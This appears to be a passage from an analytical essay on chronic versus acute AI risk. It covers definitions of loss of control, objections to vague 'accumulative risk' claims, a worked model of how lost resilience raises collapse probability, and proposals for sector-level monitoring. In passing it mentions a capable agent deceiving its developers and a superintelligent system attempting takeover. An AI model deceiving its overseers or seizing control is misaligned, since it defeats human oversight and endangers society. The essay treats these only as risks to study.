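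Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. For example, a region that can't feed itself when its software fails has lost some control. The definition also covers familiar monitoring problems, such as sensors that report too late or in too little detail. Resilience research is therefore relevant to loss of control in this wide sense, which gives it more in common with AI risk research. But studies of irrigation software can't show how likely a capable agent is to deceive its developers.

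### Can "chronic risk" mean anything?

Critics of the accumulative view can object that almost any harm might weaken society a little. If biased hiring, harmful news feeds and murky lakes all count as steps towards collapse, no evidence could refute the hypothesis, and people working on urgent dangers could lose funding and attention to other concerns. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes a related point, that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Kasirzadeh limits her scenario to social risks with the potential for significant systemic impact, but leaves setting critical thresholds to later research.

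The objection holds for vague versions of the claim, which have the same fault as vague claims about resilience. A usable claim has to specify what accumulates and which shock that accumulation makes more dangerous.

It is less clear that slow harms are drawing attention away from sudden ones. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) presents climate change and AI as rival fears and says that one has quickly moved to the front of global discussion. The headline suggests it is AI, so ecologists may have more reason than AI researchers to worry about losing attention.

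The best reply to the objection is that chronic damage makes acute events worse. Uuk and colleagues quote a paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen which argues that political polarization, partly due to recommender systems, makes it harder to pass laws against existential risks. Some arithmetic shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose a society faces one major shock every ten years and collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience, *R*. If the sizes of shocks follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, then:

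chance that a shock causes collapse = e^(−*R*)

With a resilience of 7, the chance of collapse over fifty years is about 0.5 percent. If chronic damage lowers resilience to 4, the chance rises to about 9 percent. Halving the number of shocks would then lower it only to about 4.5 percent, so in this example repairing the damage reduces the risk far more.

The result depends on how common enormous shocks are. If the chance that a shock exceeds *R* is 1/*R*² instead, the same loss of resilience raises the chance of collapse per shock from 2 percent to about 6 percent, a threefold rather than a twentyfold increase. A shock of size 20 destroys the society whether or not it has lost resilience.

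Chronic damage therefore matters most for shocks that a healthy society would survive but a weakened one would not. These could include a pandemic, a long blackout or a failed harvest. A superintelligent system that tried to take over probably belongs with the shocks of size 20. Healthy lakes and trusted councils would do little to stop it once it existed, although trust might help governments agree beforehand not to build it.

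Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with separate monitoring in each sector. The two jobs need different specialists, so hiring an ecologist to sample sediment would not take someone away from testing language models for deception. Both jobs compete for public money, but some spending serves both. For example, a waterworks that its staff can run by hand is useful during an ordinary software failure or an AI-enabled attack on the grid.
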